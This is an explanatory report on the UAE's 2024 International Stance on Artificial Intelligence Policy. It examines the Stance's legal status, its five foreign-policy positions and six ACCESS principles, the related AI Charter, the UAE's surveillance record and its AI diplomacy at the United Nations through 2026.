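# The UAE's International Stance on Artificial Intelligence Policy (2024)

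## What is the document, who issued it, and does it bind anyone?

The UAE's International Stance on Artificial Intelligence Policy (the Stance) is a brief policy document in which the federal government of the United Arab Emirates sets out what it wants from international rules on artificial intelligence. It contains five foreign-policy positions and six guiding principles, whose initials spell ACCESS. The UAE Cabinet approved it in autumn 2024. It is not a law, and nobody faces a penalty for ignoring it.

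### A federation with a stake in AI rules

The UAE is a federation of seven emirates on the Gulf: Abu Dhabi, Dubai, Sharjah, Ras Al-Khaimah, Ajman, Umm Al-Quwain and Fujairah (Article 1 of its constitution, published by Constitute as *United Arab Emirates 1971 (rev. 2009)*). Their rulers form the Federal Supreme Council, the country's highest authority. Its decisions on substantive matters need five votes, including those of both Abu Dhabi and Dubai, as Simmons explains in a study for the Forum of Federations.

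The Cabinet, which ranks below the Supreme Council, runs the federation's domestic and foreign affairs. According to the UAE Government, it meets weekly, deliberates in secret and decides by majority vote. The Prime Minister, Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, is also the ruler of Dubai.

The Cabinet has included a minister for AI since 2017, when Omar Al Olama became the first in the world to hold such a post (The National, *UAE unveils AI and data authority to create faster and smarter government*, 2026). In April 2019 the Cabinet adopted a National Artificial Intelligence Strategy 2031, which aims for global leadership in the field by 2031, according to the official notice (Dubai Protocol, *UAE Cabinet adopts National Artificial Intelligence Strategy 2031*, 2019).

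Much of the UAE's interest in other countries' AI rules is commercial. The UAE Government's *UAE Position on AI Policy* (2024), the English text of the Stance, names Emirati AI ventures including G42, which sells AI to industries from health care to defence; MGX, which invests in infrastructure and semiconductors; and the Technology Innovation Institute, which released its Falcon language model openly. Ventures like these need foreign chips, partners and customers, and other governments write many of the rules that apply to all three.

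American export controls are the obvious example, because Washington decides them. In July 2026 the UAE's ambassador there, Yousef Al Otaiba (2026), welcomed a US decision to raise the country to "A5", an export-control tier for close partners, in *Statement by Ambassador Yousef Al Otaiba*. A government in this position can try to earn the trust of the states that make these decisions, and it can take part wherever governments discuss common standards. Both aims are apparent in what the people behind the Stance said about it.

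### The two offices behind the text

According to the UAE Ministry of Foreign Affairs' announcement, *Cabinet approves UAE's stance on AI Policy* (2024), Al Olama's office wrote the Stance together with the office of Omran Sharaf, the Assistant Foreign Minister for Advanced Science and Technology. Al Olama's office also covered the digital economy and remote work at the time.

Sharaf is an engineer. He directed the Emirates Mars Mission, whose Hope probe entered Mars orbit in February 2021, and became chair of the UN committee on the peaceful uses of outer space in June 2022, according to the World Policy Conference's profile *Omran Sharaf*. So he came to AI diplomacy with some experience of a UN body that deals with a technology most of its members do not have. The President appointed him to the foreign ministry post by decree, with the rank of ambassador, as Al Amir reported in *President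 appoints Omran Sharaf as assistant to Foreign Minister*.

The two men described the purpose of the Stance rather differently. Al Olama talked mostly about the UAE's standing. He said the country "has become a significant player in the global governance of artificial intelligence" and that the policy would strengthen its leadership while tying technical progress to the well-being of society. Sharaf was more practical. He expected the policy to enhance trust with the UAE's "strategic partners", and said that aligning foreign policy with global AI standards would help Emirati companies and research institutions deal with the challenges of AI internationally.

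Sharaf's version seems more informative. In it, the Stance is meant partly to reassure governments that supply the UAE with technology and partly to help Emirati firms working abroad. Neither man presented the Stance as regulation.

### Dates, titles and languages

The document is dated September 2024. The Ministry of Cabinet Affairs announced the Cabinet's approval on Friday 11 October, as Cabral reported in *UAE's new international AI policy aims to prevent misuse of technology*. The foreign ministry posted the news on 28 October, and a reader who finds only that page could easily mistake this for the approval date.

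In its post, the ministry announces five foreign policies but lists six, because the one on international alliances appears twice in slightly different words. Middle East AI News' *UAE sets a global policy for AI* contains the same duplicate, so both probably copied one press release.

Two omissions weakly suggest that the drafters finished in early or mid-September rather than later that month. They mention the UAE's contribution to the Global Digital Compact, a UN agreement on digital cooperation, but not that UN members adopted it that September. They also leave out the joint statement on AI that the UAE and the United States issued on 23 September. However, the drafters may have known about both events and chosen not to include them.

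The document has two English titles. The cover reads "UAE Position on AI Policy", while the UAE Government's web portal uses "The UAE's International Stance on Artificial Intelligence Policy". "Position" and "stance" are equally good translations of *mawqif*, the word used in the title of the Arabic edition, the UAE Government's *موقف دولة الإمارات في سياسة الذكاء الاصطناعي* (2024). "International" appears only in the longer English title and is slightly misleading, because the document's first stated purpose is to outline the principles behind the development, deployment and governance of AI inside the UAE. Its second is to guide the country's position abroad.

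The English and Arabic editions carry the same date and match closely, with a few differences in wording. The stated aim in the English is to "set guidelines" for the UAE's international position, while the Arabic is closer to "draw broad lines", which is a little looser. The English also refers to a "diverse and intersectional community" where the Arabic refers only to Emirati society. Neither edition states which language prevails.

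There is a larger difference between the two editions and the ministry's press summary. It concerns one of the five positions, on holding states accountable for harmful AI tools. In both editions, this position covers tools that a state develops with the intention of causing harm, while the summary extends it to tools that "could cause harm or destabilization", which would include far more, even ordinary dual-use software. The document is therefore a better source than the announcement for quoting the UAE's position.

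### Legal weight

The text imposes no duties on companies and sets no penalties. It has no budget, deadlines or review date, and it names no body to follow up on it. On its portal, the UAE Government adds six "expected outcomes", none with a number or a date. One of them repeats the list of principles.

Emirati law comes about differently. As the UAE Government's *Issuing federal laws and decrees* sets out, an ordinary federal law goes through these steps:

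1. The Cabinet prepares a bill and sends it to the Federal National Council, an assembly that may pass, amend or reject it.
2. The Cabinet submits the bill to the President, who approves it and presents it to the Supreme Council.
3. The Supreme Council ratifies the bill, and the President signs it and authorises its promulgation.
4. The law takes effect one month after it appears in the official gazette, unless it sets another date.

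The National Council cannot block a law outright, since the President may promulgate one over its objection once the Supreme Council has ratified it. If a matter is urgent and the Supreme Council is between sessions, the President and the Cabinet may together issue a decree-law. It has the force of law at once, but it must go to the Supreme Council within a week for approval or rejection. A bill that only the Cabinet has approved has no legal effect.

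The Stance is a policy rather than a statute. The only approval its official announcement mentions is the Cabinet's, and the text lacks the decree number and articles a statute would have.

Cabinet decisions can still carry penalties. The session that approved the UAE's AI Charter in June 2024 also approved a list of 41 penalties for breaches of the rules against money laundering, according to the official report, the Dubai Media Office's *Chaired by Mohammed bin Rashid, UAE Cabinet reviews achievements*. Those penalties rest on existing legislation, whereas the Stance has no AI statute behind it. The law firm CMS's *AI laws and regulation in United Arab Emirates* finds no dedicated AI law in force or forthcoming, and lists the Stance under guidance and policies. Companies working with AI in the UAE do have binding obligations, but these come from more general legislation, such as the 2021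 decree-laws on personal data and cybercrime.

Latham & Watkins, another international firm, reads the Stance differently, saying that it makes adherence to the UAE's AI standards "a priority of enforcement". Nothing in either language edition supports this. The closest passage, on compliance checks within AI tools, describes something the UAE would like governments to be able to do and sets up no enforcement programme. Posting the Stance on the federal legislation portal did not make it legislation, but its presence there may add to the confusion because, according to Bayanat's *UAE Legislation*, the portal aims to gather all legislation in force.

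The Stance probably binds the federal government politically. The constitution makes the Prime Minister and ministers collectively responsible for executing the federation's general policy at home and abroad, and a minister who contradicted the Stance in public would be departing from a line the Cabinet had agreed. The Stance gives no tasks to the governments of the seven emirates, which regulate local matters outside federal competence. Other states can't hold the UAE to it, because it is a unilateral statement with no counterparty and uses verbs like "supports" and "emphasizes".

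The document's practical use is mostly diplomatic. Middle East AI News, which called it the country's first international AI policy, said it aimed to equip officials to take part in global discussions of AI governance in a coordinated way. This coordination is useful because one government office handles AI at home and another represents the country on technology abroad. If another country proposes an international alliance on AI security, for example, an Emirati delegate can support the idea in principle without first checking the UAE's position with the capital. The document is too general to determine how the delegate should vote on a particular draft.

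### The AI Charter

The Stance calls itself "an extension" of an earlier document, the UAE Government's *The UAE Charter for the Development & Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) (the AI Charter). Sources disagree about the date of the AI Charter. CMS gives June 2024, the Charter's cover is dated July, and the tracker Digital Policy Alert puts its adoption at 30 July in *Adopted AI Office Charter for Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*. All three dates are defensible because the Cabinet approved the Charter in June and Al Olama's office launched it afterwards, as Middle East AI News explains in *UAE launches AI Charter*. The launch took place at a summer camp that introduces thousands of students to AI, which suggests that students were among the intended readers.

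The Charter is only a few pages long and has twelve principles:

1. Strengthening human-machine ties: AI development should put human well-being and progress first.
2. Safety: systems should meet the highest safety standards, and the UAE "encourages modifying or removing systems that pose risks".
3. Algorithmic bias: AI should be fair and open to everyone, without discrimination.
4. Data privacy: AI needs data, but people's privacy remains a top priority.
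5. Transparency: people should be able to understand how systems work and reach decisions.
6. Human oversight: human judgement is irreplaceable, and people should correct errors and biases.
7. Governance and accountability: the technology's use should be ethical and transparent.
8. Technological excellence: the UAE seeks global leadership through innovation.
9. Human commitment: AI should serve the public good and protect fundamental rights.
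10. Peaceful coexistence with AI: progress should not compromise human security.
11. Promoting AI awareness for an inclusive future: all parts of society should have access to the benefits.
12. Commitment to treaties and applicable laws: developers and users of AI should comply with both.

The government calls the Charter a "guiding framework", and it has no more legal weight than the Stance. The safety principle, which is typical of the drafting, doesn't specify how much risk is too much or who would remove a dangerous system. The last principle sounds the most like law, but it refers only to treaties and laws that would apply anyway.

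The phrase "human oversight" does not appear in the Stance. The Stance refers to human-centred values, accountability and transparency, but it includes the idea that people should supervise and correct AI only through the sentence linking it to the earlier Charter. Even the Charter does not specify which systems need a human supervisor or what powers that person should have. A claim that the UAE has made human oversight part of its foreign policy on AI would therefore need other evidence, such as what its diplomats have said or signed.

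### Status in December 2026

No revised or replacement version of the Stance had appeared by early December 2026. The government portal still listed it as a current policy in July, and the UAE Government updated its page on the Charter on 30 June without changing the twelve principles. The Cabinet's most recent decision on AI, in November, was domestic. It approved Mira, an AI agent that will help people deal with government offices, according to Gulf News' *UAE Cabinet Approves Mira, the AI-Powered Government Concierge Agent for Streamlined Services* (2026).

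The institutions behind the Stance have changed more than its text has. In June 2026 Sheikh Mohammed announced a Federal Authority for Artificial Intelligence and Data, which takes over the work of the AI Office, the federal digital-government department and the Emirates Data Office. According to Ata's *New federal body to lead UAE's AI and digital government agenda* (2026), Al Olama leads the authority, and it reports directly to the Cabinet. Its responsibilities include developing AI legislation, so the UAE, which has no AI statute, may get one. Ata lists no foreign-policy role for it. Sharaf was still at the foreign ministry in May 2026, when he met White House and State Department officials in Washington, according to the UAE Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *H.E. Omran Sharaf Meets Officials from U.S. Department of State* (2026). If the government rewrites the Stance, the job would presumably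 fall to Al Olama and Sharaf again.

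## What does the document say the UAE wants?

The foreign-policy part of the Stance sets out five positions in five numbered sentences, about 125 words in total. They are easy to miss because the summary on the UAE Government's portal gives the objectives and the six principles but omits these positions. The positions on checkpoints, alliances and accountability would require other governments to act, while those on forums and peace mostly describe what the UAE itself intends to do.

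### Taking part in forums

The UAE's first position is that it takes part in international forums that inform future AI standards and guidelines. Other states would only have to admit Emirati delegates. The sentence stating this position doesn't specify the forums or what the delegates would argue for.

In the introduction, the UAE Government cites a UN advisory body, an alliance run by the World Economic Forum and the Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group as examples of its engagement. These differ widely in who belongs to them and whom they answer to, but the UAE expresses no preference among them. A standard that companies draw up at the World Economic Forum would apparently be as acceptable to it as one that UN members negotiate. The position would also be hard to fall short of, because it only requires the UAE to take part.

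### Transparency and checkpoints

The second position stresses transparency and "checkpoints within AI tools", which would let governments ensure compliance with ethical standards and deal with violations. The document does not define "checkpoints", but the word can't have its machine-learning meaning here, which is a copy of a model saved partway through training. The UAE Government's Arabic edition uses *nuqat taftish*, "inspection points", an ordinary phrase for police or army checkpoints on a road. The UAE Ministry of Foreign Affairs used slightly stronger wording in its press release, which described "built-in checkpoints" that governments could use to "enforce" ethical standards. Cabral's news report mentioned transparency but left out the checkpoints.

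Checkpoints could be audit points, where an examiner can find out how a system reached a decision. The best support for this reading is the UAE Government's *AI Ethics* (2022), non-binding guidelines that the Stance cites under its ethics principle. Under the guidelines, developers should consider logging the "decision journey" behind an outcome, so that someone can later trace what went wrong. The guidelines also recommend external audits of systems used for critical decisions, such as a verdict in a serious criminal case. If the UAE wants this internationally, other states would have to get developers to keep such records, and either inspect them or recognise auditors who do. The UAE has been relaxed about this at home. Organisations that use the UAE AI Office's *AI System Ethics Self-Assessment Tool* grade themselves, and the tool's introduction rules out any audit or check "during this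 time".

Checkpoints could also mean a channel inside the product through which government officials could see what the system is doing, and perhaps what its users are asking it. The wording fits this reading too, since the checkpoints are within the tools and governments, rather than auditors, rely on them. Other states would have to accept far more under this reading. An American developer selling in the Gulf might have to give Emirati officials a way into its product, and the US government would presumably want to know which other governments could demand the same. Checkpoints also might not last in open models, because anyone who downloads one can alter it and remove them.

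The audit reading is probably closer to what the drafters meant, because the UAE's own ethics guidelines use the terms "transparency" and "accountability". But the text doesn't rule out government access, and it includes none of the limits that would make such access less worrying, such as requiring a court order or notice to users. It also doesn't specify whose ethical standards the tools would have to meet.

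### AI surveillance in the UAE

How much the ambiguity matters depends partly on how governments would use their access, and human-rights organisations have documented the UAE's own practice. Human Rights Watch's *UAE* (2023) describes two cases of alleged access to a commercial product. More than a decade earlier, Emirati authorities had threatened to ban BlackBerry phones, which had encrypted messaging, until they could introduce what security researchers described as a back door. The second case is ToTok, a messaging app that was popular in the country. According to researchers whom The New York Times consulted in 2019, it let the security forces see users' messages directly, which the company denied. Neither product was an AI tool, but both cases resemble the kind of access that "checkpoints" may refer to.

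The police use AI mainly with cameras. According to Human Rights Watch, Dubai's Oyoon system connects cameras to databases of face photographs and can follow people around the city, where the ruler has boasted of having more than 300,000 cameras. The Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice's *United Arab Emirates* (2025) adds that Oyoon analyses behaviour and tracks licence plates, and that AI-powered cameras helped Dubai Police arrest 319 wanted suspects in 2018. Abu Dhabi has a similar system, Falcon Eye, which looks for patterns in footage from thousands of cameras and alerts the police, mostly to traffic matters or threats to national security. Abu Dhabi Police have also signed an agreement with Presight, a company spun off from G42, to develop more AI for policing. As of September 2025, the institute found no legislation on the use of AI in criminal proceedings.

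More than 12,000 Presight cameras watched the site of COP28, the UN climate conference that Dubai hosted in late 2023, Gambrell reported for the Associated Press in *At UN climate talks, cameras are everywhere*. The Emirati organising committee said that only the UN's security department had access to camera data from the negotiating zone, and that allegations of privacy breaches were "unfounded". Its statement did not cover the public zone or the rest of Dubai, where Emirati security services kept control of the footage. G42 and Presight did not respond to the agency's request for comment. Before the conference, Amnesty International's *UAE concerns around authorities use of digital surveillance during COP28* (2023) had called on the authorities not to conduct unlawful electronic surveillance of participants or residents, and to let people download the encrypted messaging app Signal.

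The authorities advertise the camera systems as a way to fight crime, but it is much less clear what officials do with the footage. The best-documented cases against individual critics involve phone hacking rather than AI. According to Human Rights Watch, a court sentenced the human-rights defender Ahmed Mansoor to ten years in prison in 2018 on the basis of material from his phone, which someone had infected with the Israeli spyware Pegasus. NSO Group, which makes Pegasus, denies responsibility for how its clients use it. Human Rights Watch's *World Report 2026: United Arab Emirates* (2026) again describes "invasive domestic and international surveillance" of critics, but does not single out AI.

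The UAE offers weak legal protection against state surveillance. The 2025 edition of Freedom House's *United Arab Emirates*, part of an annual survey of internet freedom, gives the country 0 out of 6 on state surveillance and privacy. The fuller 2024 edition found it unclear whether any meaningful legal oversight of government surveillance exists, and noted that the 2021 data protection law does not apply to government data or to government bodies that process personal data. If a checkpoint passed a user's data to an Emirati ministry, that law would therefore not seem to cover what the ministry did with it. Under the ethics guidelines, surveillance should not violate "internationally and/or UAE's accepted standards" of privacy and dignity, but the "and/or" might mean that meeting the domestic standard is enough.

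### Alliances

In its third position, the UAE supports international alliances for "governing, securing and developing AI systems". These tasks suit different groups of members. Common rules become more useful as more countries accept them, while an alliance to secure AI may depend on keeping chips or models away from outsiders. An alliance to develop AI could be little more than a joint investment. The Stance doesn't specify whether the alliances should be open to everyone, or what members would owe each other.

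The document also leaves out what happens when one partner objects to another. This was already a problem for Emirati companies. In December 2023, G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, said the company "cannot work with both sides" and would cut ties with Chinese hardware suppliers because of concerns among its American partners, as Gambrell reported.

### Accountability for harmful tools

The fourth position, the most ambitious, would hold states internationally accountable for developing harmful AI tools. But the official versions of the document differ on what the UAE supports and which tools it means.

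| | English edition | Arabic edition, in translation | Press release |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the UAE supports | "development" of international rules | "imposing" international rules | "implementation" of international regulations |
| Which tools | those "intended to harm or destabilize nations" | those a state develops with the aim of harming others or destabilising | those that "could cause harm or destabilization" |

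The Arabic text and the press release use firmer verbs than the English text, which leaves more room for a long negotiation that produces nothing. The difference in intent, shown in the second row, matters more. Cabral's early report repeated the press release's wording, so many English readers probably saw that version first.

To illustrate the difference with an invented example, suppose State A's intelligence service builds a voice-cloning tool to imitate a rival's generals and forge orders to their troops. State B's national laboratory releases a general speech model that people use to record audiobooks and to help patients who have lost their voices. Two years later, people with no connection to State B use its model to forge the same orders.

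All the wordings cover State A's tool, since A built it to harm another state and it plainly could. Only the press release covers State B's model, which could cause harm and eventually did, though B never intended any. No version covers the strangers, because the position is about states. This last gap is a little awkward for the UAE because Sharaf argued in Geneva in March 2025 that non-state actors' increasing access to critical technologies made international collaboration and robust regulation urgent, according to the UAE Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *UAE's Assistant Foreign Minister for Advanced Science and Technology Participates* (2025).

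Either test would be hard to turn into a workable rule. Intent is hard to prove, and State A could call its tool research. The Stance proposes no body to settle the question, no standard of proof and no penalty. It also refers to developing tools rather than using them, so a state that bought and used State A's software might not be covered. Possible harm would be easier to establish because an inspector could test the model, but almost any capable general model would fail, quite possibly including the UAE's own Falcon. The UAE promotes open models, so it has good reason to prefer the narrower wording. The press release looks more like a loose paraphrase than a change of policy.

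Even the narrower wording is too broad if taken literally. A missile-guidance system that uses AI is a tool intended to harm a nation, and the Stance makes no exception for self-defence, although it lists defence among the industries G42 serves. The UAE can hardly have meant to outlaw all military AI. The UAE Government's ethics guidelines already had clearer language, which calls on nations to avoid an arms race in lethal autonomous weapons and opposes delegating decisions about lethal force to AI systems. The Stance includes neither point, so it is little help in predicting how the UAE would vote on autonomous weapons.

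The wording also seems to leave out tools that a government uses against its own critics. The Arabic version refers to harm to "others", which in context means other states, and the English version refers to harming "nations". The second half of the position mentions protecting personal data and privacy, but it doesn't assign that duty to anyone.

### Peace and stability

Under the last position, the UAE would use AI applications and joint research "responsibly to promote peace and stability", in the region and globally. Other states would only need to supply research partners. The sentence gives no example of a suitable project, which could be anything from tracking a ceasefire to building an air-defence system.

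"Stability" is especially open to interpretation. In November 2026, Ali's *How AI helped the UAE fight fake news during recent attacks* reported an official's account of how AI had helped the authorities monitor online posts targeting the UAE's reputation. The official presented this as a response to misinformation. Someone who worries about free speech in the UAE might describe the same programme as policing opinion, and the fifth position has no criteria for telling responsible uses from irresponsible ones.

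### Advancement, collaboration and community

The six ACCESS principles take up more of the document than the positions do. They often read more like a description of the UAE's AI industry than guidance for its diplomats. Little of the advancement principle, for example, concerns other countries. Under it, the UAE commits to developing "indigenous AI tools" faster, funding start-ups, and investing in computing clusters and data centres. Its priority sectors are health care, finance, transport and agriculture.

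The passage on collaboration is closer to foreign policy. The UAE offers joint research projects, exchanges of expertise and help in writing AI standards. It also wants to bring countries' views closer through "a mechanism that enhances shared development", but doesn't describe the mechanism. It names no partner country and commits no money in the passage. The offer is friendly and quite broad, and another government would have to ask what was available.

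The same passage calls for constant consultation between government, the private sector and "public/civil organizations". Human Rights Watch reports that repression has left no independent civil society in the UAE, so it is hard to see who in the country would fill that last role independently.

The Stance does not use the phrase "developing countries", and the points relevant to them are scattered. Under collaboration, the UAE wants AI cooperation to "build capacity", without specifying whose. The introduction mentions the digital divide, but only when describing the Global Digital Compact. The community principle opens by calling equitable access to AI essential for "the development of all nations", which in the Arabic is closer to "all states and peoples". Most of the rest of the principle concerns the UAE's own researchers, start-ups and residents.

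The exception is Falcon, the one concrete thing in the document that a poorer country could use. The UAE Government cites the model's open release as a contribution to the global AI community. A university that starts from an open model avoids the cost of training its own and can adapt the model to local needs. It would still need computers to run the model, engineers who know how to adapt it, and usually data in the local language. The Stance promises none of these, and no development finance to pay for them.

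### Ethics

The ethics principle refers to eight principles from the UAE's ethics guidelines but lists nine: fairness, accountability, transparency, explainability, robustness, safety, human-centred values, sustainability and privacy. The Arabic text has the same mismatch, so this is not a translation error. The guidelines have eight because they treat "robust, safe and secure" as a single principle. The Stance splits that principle in two but still gives the total as eight.

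More importantly, the Stance's summary is stricter than the guidelines it summarizes. According to the Stance, AI systems "must operate without bias" and non-experts must be able to interpret their decisions. In the guidelines, the UAE Government only asks developers to avoid "non-operational" bias, meaning bias that is not a design feature or is not important to the system's stated purpose, and to make systems as explainable "as technically possible". The guidelines also apply only to AI that makes or informs decisions with a significant effect on people or society. Quoting the Stance as the UAE's ethical standard for AI therefore overstates that standard.

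The summary is weaker on human control. The guidelines recommend that designated people be able to override systems that significantly affect people's lives. The Stance omits both this recommendation and the AI Charter's principle of human oversight.

### Sustainability

The sustainability principle is mostly about how AI can help the environment, such as with climate change, energy efficiency and farming. The Stance gives two Emirati examples. One is BEEAH, a recycling company in Sharjah that uses AI to process waste better. The other is a strategic water reservoir and solar-powered desalination centre in Abu Dhabi, but the Stance doesn't explain how AI is involved.

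The UAE Government acknowledges that the expansion of AI, and of data centres in particular, is increasing energy consumption, a point the portal's summary leaves out. It promises only to engage with "the relevant platforms" that shape international standards for sustainability in AI, and doesn't indicate what those standards should require. It sets no target for energy use or emissions and doesn't commit to publishing how much electricity its data centres consume. It also promises significant investment in more data centres under the advancement principle, but the document doesn't try to reconcile this with the rise in energy consumption.

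The 2022 guidelines were more practical. They called for ways to measure the environmental impact of data centres' energy use, and advised developers to consider smaller models and to run systems when and where the grid is cleaner. The UAE could have proposed any of these as an international standard.

### Safety

The passage on safety is the shortest of the six, at four sentences. As evidence of its commitment to safety, the UAE cites its participation in the Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group and the creation of its Cybersecurity Council, which works to secure the country's digital infrastructure. Cybersecurity is only part of AI safety, since a model running on a secure server can still give a user dangerous instructions.

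The official texts do not clearly distinguish safety from security. The English passage, under the heading "Safety", begins with a commitment to AI "security", where the Arabic version refers to the safety of AI's use. The UAE Ministry of Foreign Affairs called the whole principle "security".

The passage contains no requirement to test models before release, no limit on their capabilities and no system for reporting incidents. The UAE doesn't ask other states for any of these either. Its ethics guidelines go somewhat further, advising operators of AI systems to assess vulnerabilities, set thresholds for acceptable results and keep a tested fallback plan. But most of that advice is about keeping a system reliable once an organisation such as a bank or court is using it. It would not help an Emirati negotiator much to discuss whether a developer should be allowed to release a very capable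 general model.

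## What has the UAE argued for at the United Nations?

The UAE called for international rules on AI at the United Nations before it wrote the Stance. In 2023 it also warned against overregulation and asked for more knowledge transfer to developing countries, but the Stance gives less attention to both points. In the General Assembly's recorded votes on autonomous weapons, the UAE abstained in 2023 and voted in favour in 2024.

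### The first Security Council debate on AI

In July 2023 Sharaf told the Security Council that in 2018 the UAE and Switzerland had proposed a group to consider the threats and opportunities of AI. He said that the High-Level Panel on Digital Cooperation followed under Secretary-General António Guterres, and that its discussions made it clear that technologies like AI "could no longer go unchecked".

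Sharaf was speaking at the Council's first debate on AI, which Britain convened on 18 July 2023 while the UAE held an elected seat. He made four points:

1. UN members should agree on rules for AI "before it is too late", including mechanisms to stop AI tools from promoting hatred and disinformation. International law should guide the use of AI.
2. AI should help with peacebuilding and de-escalation. It could detect terrorist activity in real time, for example, or reduce the risk of blaming the wrong party for an attack.
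3. AI should not reproduce real-world biases, especially against women, girls and people with disabilities.
4. Governments should avoid over-regulating AI in ways that hinder innovation. Emerging countries in particular need "flexibility and agile regulations".

The first and last points are compatible, but Sharaf didn't explain where to draw the line between them or give an example of a rule that would be too rigid. He argued for light regulation on behalf of emerging countries, but it would also suit a government that invests heavily in its own AI companies.

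Other speakers had made more specific proposals that morning, according to the official record, the UN Security Council's *9381st meeting* (2023). Guterres welcomed calls for a new UN entity on AI, inspired by bodies such as the International Atomic Energy Agency. He also wanted countries to conclude a treaty by 2026 to ban lethal autonomous weapons that function without human control. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, argued that sensible regulation starts with the ability to test a system for a given capability or flaw. Sharaf's speech took up none of these proposals, and the Stance doesn't call for testing or a new agency either.

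### The meeting on hate speech and disinformation

The UAE took up AI again on 19 December 2023, less than two weeks before its Security Council term ended. It and Albania convened a meeting on how AI affects hate speech, disinformation and misinformation. This was an Arria-formula meeting, an informal gathering of Council members that adopts no decisions, and all UN members could attend.

The UAE's choice of subject followed from its earlier diplomacy. According to Security Council Report's *Arria-formula Meeting on Artificial Intelligence*, the UAE and Britain had co-authored resolution 2686 in June, and in it the Council recognised that hate speech and extremism can contribute to conflict. The December meeting extended this concern to AI and kept the topic before the Council while members disagreed about whether it belonged there. Brazil preferred the General Assembly, and Russia opposed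 any supranational body to oversee AI.

Sharaf, who chaired the meeting with Albania's ambassador, said that countries would "inevitably" develop different AI policies. His two priorities for an international framework were to respect some of these differences and to prevent them from widening the gap between developed and developing economies. He said the "first-mover advantage" of those who developed the technology early should not perpetuate inequality, and he called for "robust knowledge transfer mechanisms" to give emerging and developing nations better access to know-how.

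In this speech, Sharaf wanted room for national differences, but he also worried that countries' varying codes of AI ethics could make consensus difficult. He didn't say which differences should be allowed under a common framework. He also didn't describe the transfer mechanisms, which could have meant anything from training courses to licences for advanced models.

The concept note for the meeting, the Permanent Missions of the UAE and Albania's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023), went further on human rights than Sharaf's two 2023 speeches, which refer to discrimination but don't use the phrase "human rights". The note warned that AI could worsen abuses and listed AI grounded in human rights among the meeting's aims. Security Council Report expected several Council members to bring up surveillance technologies that can target communities or individuals, which would have been an uncomfortable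 subject for the UAE given its own surveillance practices.

### What changed in the Stance

The Stance's position on peace and stability is its clearest link to the speeches. It repeats the substance of Sharaf's second point from July but leaves out his examples, so the speech is the better guide to what the UAE meant.

The checkpoints may also have a precursor in Sharaf's July request for mechanisms to prevent AI tools from promoting hatred, since both are controls on the tools themselves. If the Stance builds on that request, the checkpoints might be meant partly to filter what AI produces, as well as to audit it. This is a guess, because the Stance connects checkpoints with ethical standards in general.

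The emphasis on transparency is less distinctive to the UAE. Its note with Albania aimed to promote "transparency, accountability and oversight of AI systems", but Guterres had used the same words in the Council five months earlier.

The Stance drops the UAE's 2023 complaint about first movers and does not explicitly repeat its warning against over-regulation. Its offer to build capacity is also vaguer than Sharaf's request for knowledge transfer. One plausible reason is a change of audience. Sharaf's audience in the Council included developing countries, whereas he expected the Stance to build trust with the UAE's "strategic partners", some of which are first movers. A warning against heavy regulation would also have seemed odd next to a request for checkpoints.

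The fourth position, on holding states accountable for harmful AI tools, seems to be new, since neither speech includes it. The closest passage is Sharaf's statement in July that international law continues to apply in cyberspace, which is a much more familiar claim.

The UAE's diplomats in New York kept working on hate speech and disinformation, the main subject of the December meeting, although neither is among the five positions. In June 2025 the UAE's UN ambassador, Mohamed Abushahab, said that AI tools could help prevent and counter hate speech. He said the meeting with Albania had underscored the need for "inclusive AI governance". He also called for the implementation of resolution 2686, which asks UN peacekeeping and political missions to monitor and report on hate speech and extremism that harm peace and security.

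### The UN bodies and agreements behind the Stance

The Stance cites the UN's High-Level Advisory Body on AI, which Guterres announced at the July 2023 debate and established that October to analyse options for governing AI internationally. Al Olama was a member. The body's final report, *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), recommended measures including an international scientific panel, a regular policy dialogue between governments and a global fund for countries that lack computing power and skills. It did not recommend the kind of agency Guterres had discussed in the Council.

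The Stance also mentions the UAE's contribution to the Global Digital Compact of September 2024, which is a political agreement rather than a treaty. Its importance for AI is mostly institutional. A timeline in *From AI to ‘killer robots’*, published by the UN's regional information centre (UNRIC), credits the compact and the accompanying Pact for the Future with providing the mandate for a UN model of AI governance. By mid-2026, a scientific panel and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance were both at work. The panel warned that June that AI could "cause catastrophic harm".

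The UAE was pursuing a smaller project at the UN around the same time. During the General Assembly's opening week in September 2024, Al Olama took part in the launch of Artificial Intelligence for Sustainable Development, a platform that the UAE runs with the UN Development Programme. According to the UAE Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *UAE delegation participates in multiple key meetings during first day* (2024), the platform is meant to improve the data available to decision makers in the Arab region. This is more concrete than anything the Stance offers other countries under collaboration, but better data for officials in one region falls short of the transfer of know-how that Sharaf had requested.

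The General Assembly adopted two resolutions on AI in 2024, one led by the United States and the other by China. Neither went to a vote, so their adoption is weak evidence of how strongly any government supported them, and it doesn't show which one the UAE preferred.

### Al Olama at the Global Dialogue

The Global Dialogue first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. According to ITU's *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI* (2026), it brings together governments, companies, academics and civil society to discuss AI governance, and Guterres said it gave "every country a seat at the table" for the first time. Al Olama attended on behalf of the UAE's president, which was an easy way for the UAE to act on its first position, on international forums.

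In his speech, Al Olama said that access to technology and infrastructure must have priority (Combs, 2026, *Tyrannical AI can be avoided, UAE minister tells UN*). This brought back a concern from December 2023 that the Stance had played down. It also went beyond knowledge transfer, because a country with trained engineers still can't do much with AI without computing power.

The UAE Government's news agency emphasised a different part of the speech. According to its Arabic report, Al Olama urged the international community to move from regulating technology to governing its impact and results, and from concentrating on models to building wider systems around them. He argued that success would depend on trust in how people use AI, not just on having the most advanced models. He also cited the UAE as an example, describing its plan to use agentic AI, which can carry out tasks with some independence,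 in half of government operations within two years.

The call to govern results is nearly the opposite of what Sharaf said in 2023. At the December meeting, he wanted governments to shape what AI learns, not just deal with the effects afterwards.

If a hospital used AI to decide which patients a doctor should see first, a regulator following Sharaf's approach would look at the system's training data and might require changes before the hospital switched it on. A regulator following Al Olama's approach would mainly check whether patients were getting timely and fair treatment. Al Olama's approach leaves developers more freedom and can work well when harms are frequent and easy to measure. It works badly for rare disasters, because the first bad result may be the disaster.

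This may be a difference in emphasis rather than a change of policy, since the two men run different offices and a government could do both. But the Stance is closer to Sharaf's view. Checkpoints within AI tools would regulate the technology, so an Emirati delegate who proposed them now would have to explain how they fit with the minister's call to move on from such regulation.

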